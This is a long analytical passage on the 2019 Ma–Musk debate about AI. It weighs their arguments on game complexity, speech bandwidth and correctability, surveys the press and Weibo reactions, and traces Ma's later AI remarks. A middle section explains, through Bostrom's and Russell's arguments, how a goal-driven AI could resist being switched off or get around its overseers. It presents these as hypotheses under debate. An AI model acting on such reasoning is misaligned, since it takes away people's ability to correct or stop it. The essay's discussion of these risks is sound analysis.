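Ma's best argument is that people correct their mistakes, and history supports it. Early steam boilers exploded and early airliners crashed, but engineers found out why and built safer ones. AI researchers also make most of their mistakes on weak systems first. When OpenAI's boat-racing program went wrong, nobody was hurt, and the researchers published what they had learned.

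Trial and error works only if someone notices the mistake, survives it, and can still change what caused it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Existential Risks* (2002) that it is no use against a danger that could end humanity, because the first error leaves nobody to learn from it. Ma would need to show that AI can't cause mistakes of this kind or that people would always see them coming, and he tried to show neither. He told Musk that he left hard problems to others, which may be healthy for one person but assumes that other people are worrying about them.

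### Chimpanzees, Pong and the shrinking list

Musk's comparison with chimpanzees was meant to show how far AI could leave people behind. He argued that chimpanzees can't understand people, that the gap between people and AI will be at least as large, and that people therefore won't understand AI. The second premise is disputed, and Musk described such a gap vividly without giving a reason to expect it.

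The comparison supports a better argument. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and made of the same kinds of cells, but only humans build rockets, so a fairly modest biological difference had enormous results. The human brain is also unlikely to be the best possible thinking machine, since it has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts.

The physicist David Deutsch offers a counterargument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people crossed a threshold that chimpanzees never reached, because people can create explanations of anything that can be explained. If so, there is no second threshold for a machine to cross, and people could in principle understand its ideas. But that understanding may take a long time, and a machine could beat people in the meantime, just as a grandmaster can beat a student who only later understands how.

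Musk's observation that people outperform machines at fewer and fewer tasks is closer to evidence, because machines had overtaken people at one game after another. He was also right that people tend to raise the standard for intelligence when this happens.

The list of tasks that people do better than machines can shrink every year without ever becoming empty. The tasks machines have already mastered may also be the easy ones for them, since a game has fixed rules and a clear winner. As GeekWire noted in its report on the debate, AI researchers at the time distinguished between specialised programs for chess or Go and general intelligence, which they didn't expect soon. The record in 2019 supported the prediction that machines would master more tasks, but not Musk's claim that they were "guaranteed" to surpass people in "every single way".

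Musk's argument from Pong shows the same weakness more clearly. He assumed that any rate of improvement would eventually make games indistinguishable from reality, but improvement can fade away. If each decade brought half as much progress as the one before, progress would never stop, but the total would never exceed twice what the first decade brought, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. Airliners became much faster until the 1960s and have cruised at about the same speed since. Musk could answer that graphics only need to fool the human eye, which is a fixed target and probably within reach. That is convincing for games, but intelligence has no such obvious target, and engineers understand how light bounces off a wall far better than they understand thought.

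Musk's argument from Pong also gives no date. He was content for the progress to take 10,000 years, yet a few minutes later he told Ma that "we don't have much time", and the argument can't support both statements.

### From checkers to reality

Musk's most technical argument was that AI is advancing through increasing "degrees of freedom", from checkers through chess and Go to reality. He didn't define the term, but he spoke of orders of magnitude, which suggests he meant the number of possible positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions (a 5 followed by 20 zeros), according to Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) in *Checkers Is Solved*. For chess, Tromp estimated about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10⁴⁴* by sampling two million random positions and working out which could arise in a real game. He had also helped to count Go positions exactly, and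 Chessprogramming wiki's *John Tromp* gives all 171 digits of the answer.

| Game | Possible positions | Increase over the previous game | What computers had achieved by August 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | | Better than any person; weakly solved |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | about 10²⁴ times | Better than any person; unsolved |
| Go | 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ | about 4 × 10¹²⁵ times | Better than any person; unsolved |

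Musk had the order right, and the steps are as huge as he suggested. He was wrong that checkers is very easy to solve and that every possible version is known. Schaeffer and colleagues began in 1989, used more than 200 processors at the peak in 1992, gave up for several years because the problem was too hard, and finished in 2007. They proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and found a strategy that never loses from the starting position. Researchers call such a game *weakly solved*. A game is *strongly solved* when the right result is known for every position that can arise. For checkers, those results were known only for the 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces on the board, about one in 13 million of the total. Schaeffer told IEEE Spectrum, in *checkers solved*, that working out every position would have taken decades.

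Musk's list of games therefore mixes solving a game with playing it better than people. Researchers have solved checkers but not chess or Go, though computers beat people at all three. Only beating people matters for his argument, and computers could do that in checkers before the game was solved. The program Chinook was much stronger than any human player by 1996, 11 years before the proof.

The number of positions is also a poor guide to how hard a game is for a computer. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish the size of a game from the difficulty of choosing good moves in it. Go-moku, or five in a row, has roughly 10¹⁰⁵ positions on a 15 × 15 board, far more than chess has, but researchers solved it before checkers because its good moves are easier to find.

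AlphaZero's training times also support this. Shogi has about 10⁷¹ positions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), far more than chess. Yet Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported that AlphaZero overtook the leading shogi program in under two hours and the leading chess program in four. The comparison is imperfect because programmers had been refining superhuman chess programs for 20 years. Even so, AlphaZero's training time did not increase with the number of possible positions. In chess, it examined only 80,000 positions a second, against its opponent's 70 million, and won because it chose better positions to examine.

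Moving from Go to the real world is a different kind of step. In Go, a program knows the rules exactly, sees the whole board, and learns at the end who won. It can play millions of practice games in a few days, each at almost no expense. Nobody has a complete list of the rules of a hospital or a war, and much of what matters is hidden. The result may arrive years later, and people will disagree about whether it was good. Practice is also limited, since a robot can't learn to drive by crashing five million cars. Silver, Hubert and colleagues observed that Go suits neural networks especially well even among board games, because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and every game ends in a win or a loss.

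The games do show that the methods were becoming more general, since Deep Blue played one game and AlphaZero played three. Musk would have had a better argument if he had counted how many different problems one method could handle instead of citing positions.

### Thirty-nine bits a second

Musk's last argument was that people communicate too slowly to keep up with computers unless implants speed up their communication. He measured the gap in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

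Six days after the debate, the linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues published *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency* (2019), which measured how fast speech conveys information. They recorded people reading the same texts aloud in 17 languages. For each language, they multiplied the syllables spoken per second by the average information in a syllable, given the one before it. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable tend to talk faster, so the rates are similar across languages, at about 39 bits a second.

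Musk's figure of a few hundred bits was thus several times too generous to people. The link he imagined for a computer carries a terabit, or 10¹² bits, per second, which is about 26 billion times faster than speech:

10¹² ÷ 39 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁰

In one second, that link can carry as much information as a person would convey in about 800 years of nonstop talking. At 39 bits a second, the 45 minutes Ma and Musk spent on stage come to about 105,000 bits, or 13 kilobytes, which the link could carry in a tenth of a microsecond.

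The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, though. Coupé and colleagues counted information after allowing for how predictable each syllable is, and left out tone of voice and gesture. A terabit link's capacity counts raw digits, many of them redundant, whether or not they are worth sending. A few bits can also matter a great deal, since a general can start a war with one sentence and a person can give orders to machines that communicate much faster.

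Speed matters more for supervision. If a machine makes thousands of decisions while a person reads one line about them, the person can't check them beforehand and may not catch up afterwards. This problem would remain even if the machine were no more intelligent than its supervisor.

Implants might help less than Musk hoped. A faster connection would help people send thoughts they already have, but it wouldn't help them form thoughts faster. His own comparison with chimpanzees also counts against implants, because a chimpanzee with a terabit implant still wouldn't understand people. If AI gets as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees, the speed of the connection will be the smaller part of the problem.

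### Why a more capable machine would be dangerous

Ma could have accepted all of these arguments without accepting that AI was dangerous. Musk said almost nothing about why faster and more intelligent machines would do harm, beyond "I hope they're nice" and the suggestion that a computer might grow impatient. GeekWire wrote that he saw poor prospects for humans if AI agents decided to "go rogue", but he never mentions that possibility in the full text that Boreham and Ding published. He certainly believed in the danger, and Axios' *Elon Musk* reported that he had called AI an "existential threat" in an interview, but he didn't argue for that view in Shanghai.

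Other people had supplied the missing argument, starting with the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

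If Good was right, people might have little time to correct mistakes in the way Ma described. Good may have been wrong about the speed, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last. His condition that the machine be docile matters either way, but he didn't explain why a machine might not be.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes two claims. The first is that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. AlphaGo Zero is a small example. It became better at Go than any human, but nothing in its training gave it any goal except winning at Go. More training would have made it a stronger player without changing that goal.

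His second claim is that some of the same means are useful for very different goals. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, if nobody changes the goal, and if it has more money, energy and computing power. People may want to switch the machine off or use those resources for something else. A machine with an unsuitable goal would then have a reason to get around them, and one far more capable than people would probably succeed.

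The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible*, published six weeks after the debate, that the trouble with AI comes from how engineers build it. They give a machine a fixed objective and make it as good as possible at achieving it. But people can't write down everything they care about, and the machine's plans don't account for whatever they leave out. Ma came close to this point in his last speech, when he said that smart people know what they want and how to get it, while wise people know what they don't want. By that definition, a machine with an incomplete objective is smart but not wise. Ma took comfort in his belief that machines would never be wise, but Russell's argument implies that this is the reason to worry about them.

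The best-known objection comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans have both because they evolved by competing with each other, but engineers design machines, and a machine can be brilliant at solving problems without wanting power over anyone. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, took the same view. Their argument is a good answer to films about robots that hate people and to Musk's picture of an impatient computer.

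It's a weaker answer to Bostrom and Russell, who don't assume that machines would wish to dominate. Russell imagines a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. If someone might switch it off on the way and it can prevent this, doing so makes the coffee more likely to arrive, so the robot would have a reason to resist even without a survival instinct.

When Russell put this to LeCun in an online exchange a few weeks after the Shanghai debate, LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would build such a robot without safeguards, and that engineers could add new ones whenever it did something unforeseen. This is Ma's argument about mistakes, made by someone who knew how the machines worked. It's sound as long as people can still change the machine, but a machine that plans ahead to protect its objective may prevent them from doing so.

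It was unclear in 2019 whether real machines would behave like the coffee robot. The reasoning applies to a system that understands its surroundings well enough to know that people can switch it off, and that makes long-term plans around a single objective. AlphaGo Zero planned only moves on a Go board, so it could not take its off switch into account. Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain what people want. When someone reaches for the switch, such a machine has evidence that it is about to do something unwelcome, and so has a reason to let itself be stopped. He thought this could work, which makes him more hopeful than Musk sounded on stage. But engineers would have to give up fixed objectives, which they had used in nearly everything they had built until then, including the programs Musk cited.

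## How the audience, the press and social media reacted

People who commented on the debate at the time mostly discussed Musk's manner, the two men's faces, the aliens, and how odd it was to hear Ma recommend a 12-hour working week. Very few discussed whether Ma or Musk had the better argument about intelligent machines.

### In the hall

Reuters quoted two disappointed audience members. Simon Zhang, who worked in technology, said the speakers "were each talking about their own separate topics" and the talk was less exciting than he had expected. He thought Musk, who had arrived in Shanghai that morning, had jet lag. In BusinessLIVE's version of the report, a man who gave his name as Cheney said Musk had made the same remarks about AI "millions of times before" and Ma "was just being Jack Ma".

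These complaints are about a lack of news and are not scornful. People had hoped for announcements but heard the usual warnings from Musk and optimism from Ma.

Reuters also quoted a post by the Chinese website Sina Technology on Weibo, China's Twitter-like service. Sina noted that Musk was at times lost for words and called the opening of the "Double Ma Meeting" "a bit cold". The sharpest exchange came much later. Musk's name in Chinese is Masike, and CGTN reported that people were also calling the event the "clash between the two Mas".

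Newspapers that reprinted the Reuters report wrote their own headlines. BusinessLIVE chose "same old, same old". Dawn's *Tesla's Musk, Alibaba's Ma talk aliens and AI, skip issues like trade* was neutral, while Free Malaysia Today's *Audience left disappointed by Musk and Ma’s ‘safe’ discussion* (2019) presented the views of two listeners as those of the whole audience. All three articles rest on Zhang and Cheney, though readers who find them online might take them for separate verdicts.

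Bloomberg described a livelier room, writing that the two men "didn't disappoint", that droves of people left their seats with cameras for Musk, and that the largely Chinese audience was "both awestruck and dumbfounded". AFP wrote that the dialogue "challenged attendees to keep up", in a report that Pakistan's Express Tribune headlined *Ma vs. Musk*. These accounts can all be true, since a crowd may rush to photograph a famous man and then struggle to follow him. Ma and Musk also spoke in English, which probably made their jokes harder for the audience to understand.

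### The foreign press

Bloomberg's reporters clearly preferred Ma. They called him "the more polished and down-to-earth speaker" and wrote that he "came across as more reasonable than the erratic Musk", who seemed disoriented after a late flight across the Pacific. They complained that Musk trailed off into tangents about the timeline of civilisation and the pace of technology, and they twice compared him to a Bond villain. But they were judging how the two men spoke, and they repeated Ma's claim that machines would never surpass their makers without examining whether it was true.

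Five days after the debate, the technology site The Next Web ran the harshest headline, *Elon Musk seemed unhinged ‘debating’ AI with Jack Ma* (2019). The article called the talk a "strange, awkward, passive-aggressive bicker" and said it consisted largely of meandering speeches by Musk about how the Earth was doomed. It praised Ma's reply about the 7.4 billion people who would stay on Earth as "perfectly-delivered".

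The Next Web's summary was unfair to Musk, whom it quoted as saying he was "very pro Earth". The article also left out Ma's claim that people could never make anything smarter than themselves, which let it side with him without defending the weakest part of his case. It closed with a milder comparison than its headline, saying that Musk wanted to solve the biggest possible problems with future technology, while Ma wanted to help people now with existing technology.

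Musk's deadpan delivery was part of the trouble. He said people asked him whether he had been to Area 51, the American military site that many UFO enthusiasts connect with aliens, and that SpaceX had an Area 59, which was "eight better". The Next Web's writer couldn't tell whether he meant this to be funny. GeekWire listed it among the memorable moments, and its article showed no sign of confusion.

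Wccftech (2019), another technology site, criticized both men for "stammering and pontifications" and concluded that "nothing of substance emerged". It also made one of the few criticisms of what Ma had proposed, which was that he hadn't said whether people would earn the same wages if they worked only 12 hours a week. It faulted Musk for moving on to the pointlessness of jobs instead of asking about this. This was a better objection than most of those about awkwardness, because Ma's promise of more free time depends on people being able to afford it.

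RADII (2019), a site about contemporary Chinese culture, treated the event as comedy. It called the talk one of the most awkward debates ever on the future of humanity and offered to spare readers the "48 minutes of shifty eyes, stilted speech and cringeworthy banter". It mocked the two men fairly evenly, writing that Musk "actually just wanted to talk about aliens" and that Ma's wish for robots to look after old people was "a true win for filial piety".

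Plenty of other foreign coverage was straightforward. The BBC and GeekWire described the disagreement without mocking it, as did *Elon Musk and Jack Ma discuss AI* (Aamir, 2019), a short report on the technology site TechSpot. *Elon Musk and Jack Ma Debate AI at World AI Conference*, published by Pandaily, an English-language site that covers Chinese technology, called the dialogue "not very fluid" but said it gave "some good insight" into how industry leaders were preparing for AI. getAbstract, which sells summaries of books and talks, was more positive, calling the two men's views "honest and at times incisive".

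### Chinese state media and Ma's own company

*Jack Ma comments on AI era in a dialogue with Elon Musk* (2019), published by the state news agency Xinhua, did not report that the two men disagreed. It said that Ma "painted a rosy picture" of AI, quoted him on jobs, leisure and the 12-hour week, and reported his hope that robots would care for the elderly. It did not quote Musk or mention that he expected machines to surpass people. It said only that he ran Tesla and had exchanged thoughts with Ma on several topics.

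CGTN, also state-owned, did report the disagreement. Its article listed what the men agreed and disagreed about, and quoted Musk's prediction that people would be surpassed "in every single way, guaranteed". It ended by inviting readers to the conference to hear industry leaders discuss "this fascinating yet dangerous technology". Since a state broadcaster called AI dangerous while promoting the government's own AI conference, Xinhua's omission of Musk's warning is weak evidence of a general ban on the subject.

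China Daily's condensed transcript, by He and He, likewise gave both men's arguments. Sixth Tone's *Jack Ma, Elon Musk Kick Off World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2019), from a site owned by a state-run Shanghai media group, was neutral in tone but misreported Musk. It reported him as saying that AI research lacked imagination and should have developed even faster, when he had warned that many researchers couldn't imagine anything smarter than themselves.

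None of these four outlets mocked either speaker, most likely because the state was hosting them both. State reporters would probably have been just as polite about a debate on another subject. All four reports were in English, so they show how Chinese state media presented the debate to foreigners but are little evidence of what Chinese readers saw.

Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing business of Ma's company, described the debate as an exchange of ideas and opened its account with his joke that he had just come back from Mars. Alibaba also owned the South China Morning Post, the Hong Kong newspaper for which Dai covered the debate, but her report was not promotional. She explained both men's positions and wrote that "sparks didn't actually fly".

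### Weibo and Twitter

The Chinese news portal ifeng published nine comments on the debate in *马云和马斯克就这么“吵”起来了 中外网友们站谁呢?* (2019), whose title translates in part as "Whose side are Chinese and foreign internet users on?" Five of the comments came from Weibo. The other four had no user names and were apparently translated from Twitter.

Commenters disagreed about which man came off better. One thought Ma's views were better and smarter. Another said that "Teacher Ma" had met his match in a man who could out-boast and outwork him. A third contrasted Musk's technological wisdom with Ma's humanistic wisdom, and a fourth said that Musk was to Ma as AI was to humans, which could be a compliment to either. Another wondered how these big shots had made so much money.

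The sharpest comments were about working hours. One Weibo user wrote "说好的福报呢", roughly "So where's the blessing you promised?" Ma had used the word *fubao*, or blessing, that spring to defend 996. Another user raised the same question about wages as Wccftech, asking whether people who worked four hours a day, three days a week, were supposed to spend the rest of the time living on the north-west wind, a Chinese idiom for going hungry.

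Foreign reporters noticed the contradiction too. GeekWire cited a Washington Post report that some Chinese observers found Ma's remark grimly ironic. *Jack Ma, Elon Musk Debate AI, Aliens and Mars* (Gandolfo, 2019), published in an expatriate magazine, called the 12-hour week "a far cry" from the life Ma had promoted earlier in the year.

Twitter users joked mostly about the two men's faces. The Indian broadcaster NDTV (2019) collected tweets that it said had Twitter laughing, including one from the humour site 9GAG: "Find someone who looks at you the way Jack Ma looks at Elon Musk". Another user called the pair a "Powerhouse Couple". The few tweets in the collection about AI were polite. One user thought Ma was smarter, two leaned towards Musk, and one thought both were right because neither could predict what AI would do in the next decade or two.

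RADII reported that many Weibo users wrote "Musk looks so nervous", and that people on Weibo and Twitter kept saying the two men were not on the same wavelength. It also quoted a tweet by Elliott Zaagman, who said both seemed "like they would be awful to hang out with".

These collections overlap more than they appear to. Lulu Yilun Chen, one of the three reporters behind Bloomberg's unflattering account of Musk, also tweeted during the session that there was "absolutely no dialogue here" and that "Jack's expression says it all". Both RADII and NDTV reprinted the tweet, and Gandolfo's article used pictures from her Twitter account, including one in a joke about aliens. Much of the foreign impression of an awkward morning therefore came from her. NDTV's description of the men's exasperated looks and raised eyebrows closely follows AFP's, and ifeng took much of its report from the foreign press,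 including Wccftech.

In one of Chen's tweets, Musk answers Ma's "It's great to die" with "that's probably true", which supports AFP's version of the exchange.

### The missing moderator

Wang Feng, a Chinese journalist, tweeted that the session was the world's strongest reminder of why moderators exist and why they need to be paid. He added that the rich and clever were certainly not going to moderate themselves. Wccftech reprinted his tweet in an article arguing that the AI industry needed a serious public debate and had just missed its chance to have one.

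Wang had identified the cause of the most common complaint, which was that the two men had talked past each other. Zhang in the hall, Chen on Twitter, the Weibo users whom RADII quoted and Pandaily's reporter all said this in some form. They exaggerated a little, because Ma and Musk did eventually contradict each other directly. Chen tweeted before that, when the conversation was "getting off to quite a start". But even when they disagreed, neither man made the other explain himself. A competent moderator would have asked Ma which science he was relying on and Musk why a more intelligent machine would do any harm.

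A moderator might not have been so bold, though, because the organisers would have chosen the moderator, and they wanted a successful opening for a government conference. A polite host with a list of topics could easily have made the conversation smoother without adding any argument.

### AI researchers

Michael Wooldridge, apparently the Oxford computer scientist, tweeted that the session had "lots of jokes", along with thoughts about AI and living on Mars. No other AI researcher's reaction is easy to find. Searches turn up nothing from the time on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI publish, or in ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translated Chinese writing about AI.

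Researchers may well have had unrecorded discussions about the debate. But they had little reason to study it, since neither speaker was a researcher and people in the field had known stronger versions of Musk's argument for years. Even the exchange between Russell and LeCun a few weeks later grew out of an article LeCun had co-written, not anything said in Shanghai.

### How widespread the ridicule was

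The debate was widely mocked in one part of the English-language press, but not in the coverage as a whole. Among the foreign outlets, The Next Web, Wccftech and RADII were openly derisive, and Bloomberg was derisive about Musk. The BBC, GeekWire, TechSpot, Pandaily and the Chinese state outlets were not derisive.

Musk fared worse than Ma in the 2019 reactions. Writers mocked his pauses, his nerves and his talk of aliens, but almost never his prediction. Ma's critics mostly accused him of hypocrisy over working hours, and very few called him ignorant about AI. RADII came closest when it quoted his line that computers have chips and men have hearts, then added, "That was deep, or something."

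There is very little evidence of how ordinary viewers reacted. GeekWire called the session widely watched, and TechCentral, a South African site that carried Bloomberg's excerpts, reported that it "went viral on social media", but neither gave a figure. Weibo had more than 480 million monthly users that summer, and ifeng printed five of their comments. Editors choose comments that are funny or sharp, which favours mockery, and people who are only mildly interested rarely post. Twitter is blocked in mainland China, so its users were a poor sample of Chinese opinion. The Weibo comments show that some Chinese viewers laughed at Ma over 996 and that some found Musk nervous, but not how many did, or whether Chinese viewers were less worried about AI than Americans.

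### The clips after 2019

By 2021, at least one writer found the debate's awkwardness charming. In KrASIA's *Every company is an AI company, and AI is love?*, a newsletter on Asian technology, he called the "clumsy exchange" the conference's cultural high point. He had just sat through that year's conference, which he found bland, and he thought Chinese technology bosses now had good reasons to be forgettable.

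OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 a clip of the debate circulated again, and this time Ma's opinion of computers attracted attention. Musk joked at Ma's expense that Ma "makes a strong case for computers being way smarter than humans", as Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Jack Ma 'Makes Strong Case' For Computers Being Smarter* reported.

Benzinga, a financial news site, muddled the exchange. It reported that Ma said machines would be much more clever than people and that Musk "very much" disagreed, which made Musk look like the sceptic. Musk was actually disagreeing with Ma's claim that people could never create anything smarter than themselves.

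Musk's joke is good evidence that the clip had taken on a new meaning, but it doesn't tell us much about whether the public had turned on Ma, because Musk had been his opponent, owned Twitter by then, and could count on press coverage for almost anything he posted. Searches in Chinese turn up no similar wave of mockery after ChatGPT's release. More people may have mocked Ma once anyone could talk to a chatbot, since his claims were then easier to laugh at, but nobody seems to have measured this.

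Scammers also used footage of the debate. In June 2023 a Facebook post showed Ma and Musk on the Shanghai stage, apparently presenting "Quantum AI", software that would supposedly earn $1,500 in five hours by trading cryptocurrency. In *Facebook post repackages old video to hawk cryptocurrency promise*, a report for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, O'Rourke (2023) compared the post with the original video and found that someone had added the graphics between the two men. The post linked to a site that mentioned neither of them.

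## What Ma and Musk said and did about AI before and after

In Shanghai, Musk mostly repeated what he had been saying about AI for years. Ma's calm was more recent. In 2017 he had warned of decades of trouble from new technology and said it might even start a world war.

### Ma's warnings in 2017 and 2018

In April 2017 Ma told a conference of entrepreneurs in Zhengzhou, China, that the future held more pain than happiness. According to Bloomberg's report that year, he was talking about the whole world over the next 30 years, and saw AI as only one cause of the pain, along with the internet and longer lives. He expected social conflict in every industry. He also thought machines should do only what people can't, so that they would remain partners rather than replacements. Wccftech's article on the debate quoted the remark about pain but presented it only as a warning that AI would hurt certain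 people.

That advice makes sense only if engineers could build machines that replace people. In the same speech, Ma predicted that in 30 years Time magazine would probably put a robot on its cover as the best chief executive of the year. This is hard to reconcile with what he told Musk, because running a company takes the kind of experience he later called "smart". He may only have wanted to startle an audience of chief executives.

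Two months later, at a conference that Alibaba held in Detroit, Ma told CNBC that "the third technology revolution may cause the Third World War" (Segarra, 2017, *Jack Ma*, Fortune). He reasoned that earlier technological revolutions had caused the first two world wars, so he worried about people fighting each other rather than machines turning on them. He said that "humans will win" against machines, and that nobody should make machines like humans.

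At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018, Ma said AI and robots would destroy many jobs. He also said that a computer would "always be smarter than you are" but could never be as wise as a person. In his debate with Musk, he made the same distinction but used "smart" to describe people instead. He also talked in Davos about the "love quotient" (LQ), which he joked about again with Musk.

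Later in 2018, according to Wccftech, Ma said that "New Manufacturing", his name for factories run on data, would bring "a wave of threats and opportunities". He asked business leaders to help people adapt instead of making them more anxious. Alibaba sold the cloud computing such factories would need, and factory owners who feared being left behind were likely customers, so even his warnings were good for its business.

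Ma was therefore consistent about wisdom and the heart, but much less so about jobs. In 2017 and 2018 he had expected job losses and conflict, while in Shanghai he said that people had always feared for their jobs and had always ended up with more of them. He had also gone from saying that machines would never be wise to saying that people could never make anything smarter than themselves, and nobody seems to have asked him why he took this stronger view.

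### 996 and the worries of Europe

In March 2019 Chinese programmers started an online protest against 996 called "996.ICU", a joke that people who work such hours end up in intensive care. In April Ma told Alibaba's staff that the chance to work 996 was a huge blessing, and asked when they would do it if not while they were young. After heavy criticism he wrote that no company should force employees to work such hours, but he still praised people who chose to.

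A 996 week is 72 hours long, six times the 12-hour week Ma described to Musk four months later. Ma's defence is that people who want to succeed must work hard now, while machines will give everyone more leisure later. His earlier prediction supports this. He told CNBC in June 2017 that within 30 years people would work "four hours a day and maybe four days a week", so he didn't invent the short week in Shanghai to repair the damage from 996.

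That answers the charge of contradiction, but better machines might bring employers more profit and their staff no extra free time if employers can ignore legal limits on hours. Machines have made workers more productive for two centuries, and working hours fell partly because unions and governments forced employers to shorten them. Chinese law already limited the normal week to 44 hours when Ma praised a 72-hour week. China's Supreme People's Court declared 996 illegal in August 2021.

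Ma made his best-known remark about European worry at the VivaTech conference in Paris on 16 May 2019, in an interview with the French advertising executive Maurice Lévy. "I worry about Europe, and I worry about the worries of Europe," he said, according to Soo's report in Alibaba's South China Morning Post, *Alibaba’s Jack Ma says he is ‘worried’ Europe will stifle innovation*. VentureBeat (2019) quoted the remark as "I worry, I worry about the worries of Europe".

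Ma was talking about regulation. Europe had brought in its strict data-protection law, the GDPR, a year earlier, and Ma complained that Europeans wrote rules as soon as they began to worry. He said Chinese entrepreneurs solved problems first and thought about rules afterwards, and that Alibaba had grown fast because most Chinese officials didn't know how to make laws for the internet. Morris (2019) and Soo both reported the speech as a complaint about over-regulation, Morris in the China Daily article *Rules and red tape holding back tech revolution, says Ma*.

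VentureBeat objected that Ma had left out the censorship that kept Google, Facebook and Twitter out of China, and the limits on foreign ownership. Both had protected Chinese companies from competition.

Ma also discussed AI in the Paris talk. He imitated someone fretting that AI would destroy human life, then said that Alibaba was using it "to catch bad guys", an example he also gave Musk in Shanghai. He told the Paris audience that the technological revolution was a problem or an opportunity depending on their mentality, and that worried people would go on worrying.

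Ma told a European audience that it worried too much about technology, and he contrasted Europe with China on when to write laws. He did not say that Americans or Europeans feared superintelligence more than Chinese people did. He also had a commercial reason to complain, because much of Alibaba's business depended on its users' data, as Qu and Zhao (2019) pointed out in *Jack Ma*. In January he had told the Davos forum that Alibaba preferred Africa to Europe because Europe was "too anxious" about data and privacy.

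### Ma's fall from favour and return

Ma retired as Alibaba's chairman as planned, and left its board on 1 October 2020. On 24 October he gave a speech at a financial forum in Shanghai that had far worse consequences for him than anything he said to Musk. He accused China's state banks of thinking like pawnshops, since they lent only against collateral, and said regulators were holding back innovation by trying too hard to avoid risk. He called the Basel Committee, which sets international rules for banks, a club for the elderly.

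Ma was repeating his complaint from Paris, this time about his own government. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, was about to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong and raise at least $34 billion, more than any company had raised in a listing. On 3 November, two days before trading was to start, the Shanghai exchange halted the sale.

Many observers took the halt as punishment for the speech. Chinese officials said they had acted to protect financial stability. They had some grounds for saying so, because Ant earned about 90% of its revenue from financial services and the central bank had wanted to supervise it as a financial company since 2018. Both explanations may be true, and the timing suggests that the speech at least brought the decision forward.

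Ma then disappeared from public view for almost three months, until he spoke to rural teachers by video on 20 January 2021. He later lived in Tokyo, where he studied farming and food production as a visiting professor. In January 2023 Ant announced an ownership change that cut his voting share from about 50% to 6%. He reappeared in China that March, and in February 2025 he attended Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders in Beijing. Kenh14's *Jack Ma tái xuất*, a Vietnamese report from 2026, described him as a symbol of excess in financial technology who had become a possible contributor to China's technological ambitions.

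Ma's views on AI had no part in his fall, but the fall limits how much anyone can learn from what he has said about AI since. Before October 2020 he gave long interviews and argued with people on stage. Most of his later remarks come from accounts that Alibaba, his foundation or a school his partners founded chose to publish, and nobody in them challenges him. If he had doubts about AI, he would have good reasons to keep them private.

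### What Ma has said about AI since 2023

When Ma returned to China in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, he visited Hangzhou's Yungu School, which Alibaba partners founded. According to the school, he said that such programs were only the start of the AI era, and that people should use AI to solve problems and not be controlled by it. He also said that people's strength and brainpower couldn't match a machine's, but machines had only chips while people had hearts. This is a pun in Chinese, where the words for "chip" and "heart" are both pronounced *xin*. He had drawn the same contrast in his debate with Musk, but in English, where the pun doesn't work.

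In December 2024 Ma told Ant's staff that AI would bring changes beyond everyone's imagination over the next 20 years. In April 2025 he told Alibaba's cloud division that engineers had a duty to make AI understand and serve people better, not replace them. In January 2026 he told 100 rural teachers to stop hesitating over whether to use AI and to work out how to teach children to use it well. He thought the important gap between people would be in curiosity, imagination and judgement, not in technology. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reported this talk, and recalled the April speech, in *馬雲：AI時代不是讓孩子記得更多 而是提出好問題*.

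Ma sounded more urgent in March 2026, when he went back to Yungu School with the heads of Alibaba and Ant. He said that AI had arrived fast, that its effect on society was greater than people had imagined, and that nobody was ready, according to 世界新聞網's *馬雲：AI讓教育降低死記硬背 孩子更多時間學藝術和運動*. He wanted schools to change quickly and help children learn to live with AI. Children could spend less time memorising and more time on music, painting and sport, he said. Kenh14 reported that the executives expected AI to cut working hours sharply and make society much richer, but also to eliminate many occupations.

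None of these remarks shows Ma withdrawing or repeating his claim that people can never make anything smarter than themselves. The 2023 remark about brainpower comes closest to a revision. It may only repeat what he had conceded in Shanghai, that machines would be "much more clever", but this time he did not add that they could never be smarter than people. He also warned people not to let AI control them, which would be odd advice if he still thought such control impossible.

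Ma's mood has changed more clearly than his ideas about AI. In 2019 he told Musk that he never worried about problems he couldn't solve. In 2026 he said that nobody had prepared enough, which is closer to his warnings of 2017. But he was still talking about schools and jobs, and he has apparently never said in public that AI could endanger humanity.

Ma still has a financial stake in AI through Alibaba. He became the company's largest shareholder in early 2024, and in February 2025 it promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $55 billion, in AI infrastructure. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects machines to do 99.9% of all thinking one day, according to Zaobao's *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026).

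Ma has no formal post at Alibaba, but his appearances help the company. In June 2026 he planted rice with Alibaba executives at a retreat. *Hard work and endurance* (Shen, 2026) interpreted the retreat as a signal of resilience while the company invested heavily in AI. On 26 November he visited T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, and Alibaba supplied the press with a photograph of him giving its engineers a thumbs-up (National Business Daily, 2026).

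### Musk's warnings before Shanghai

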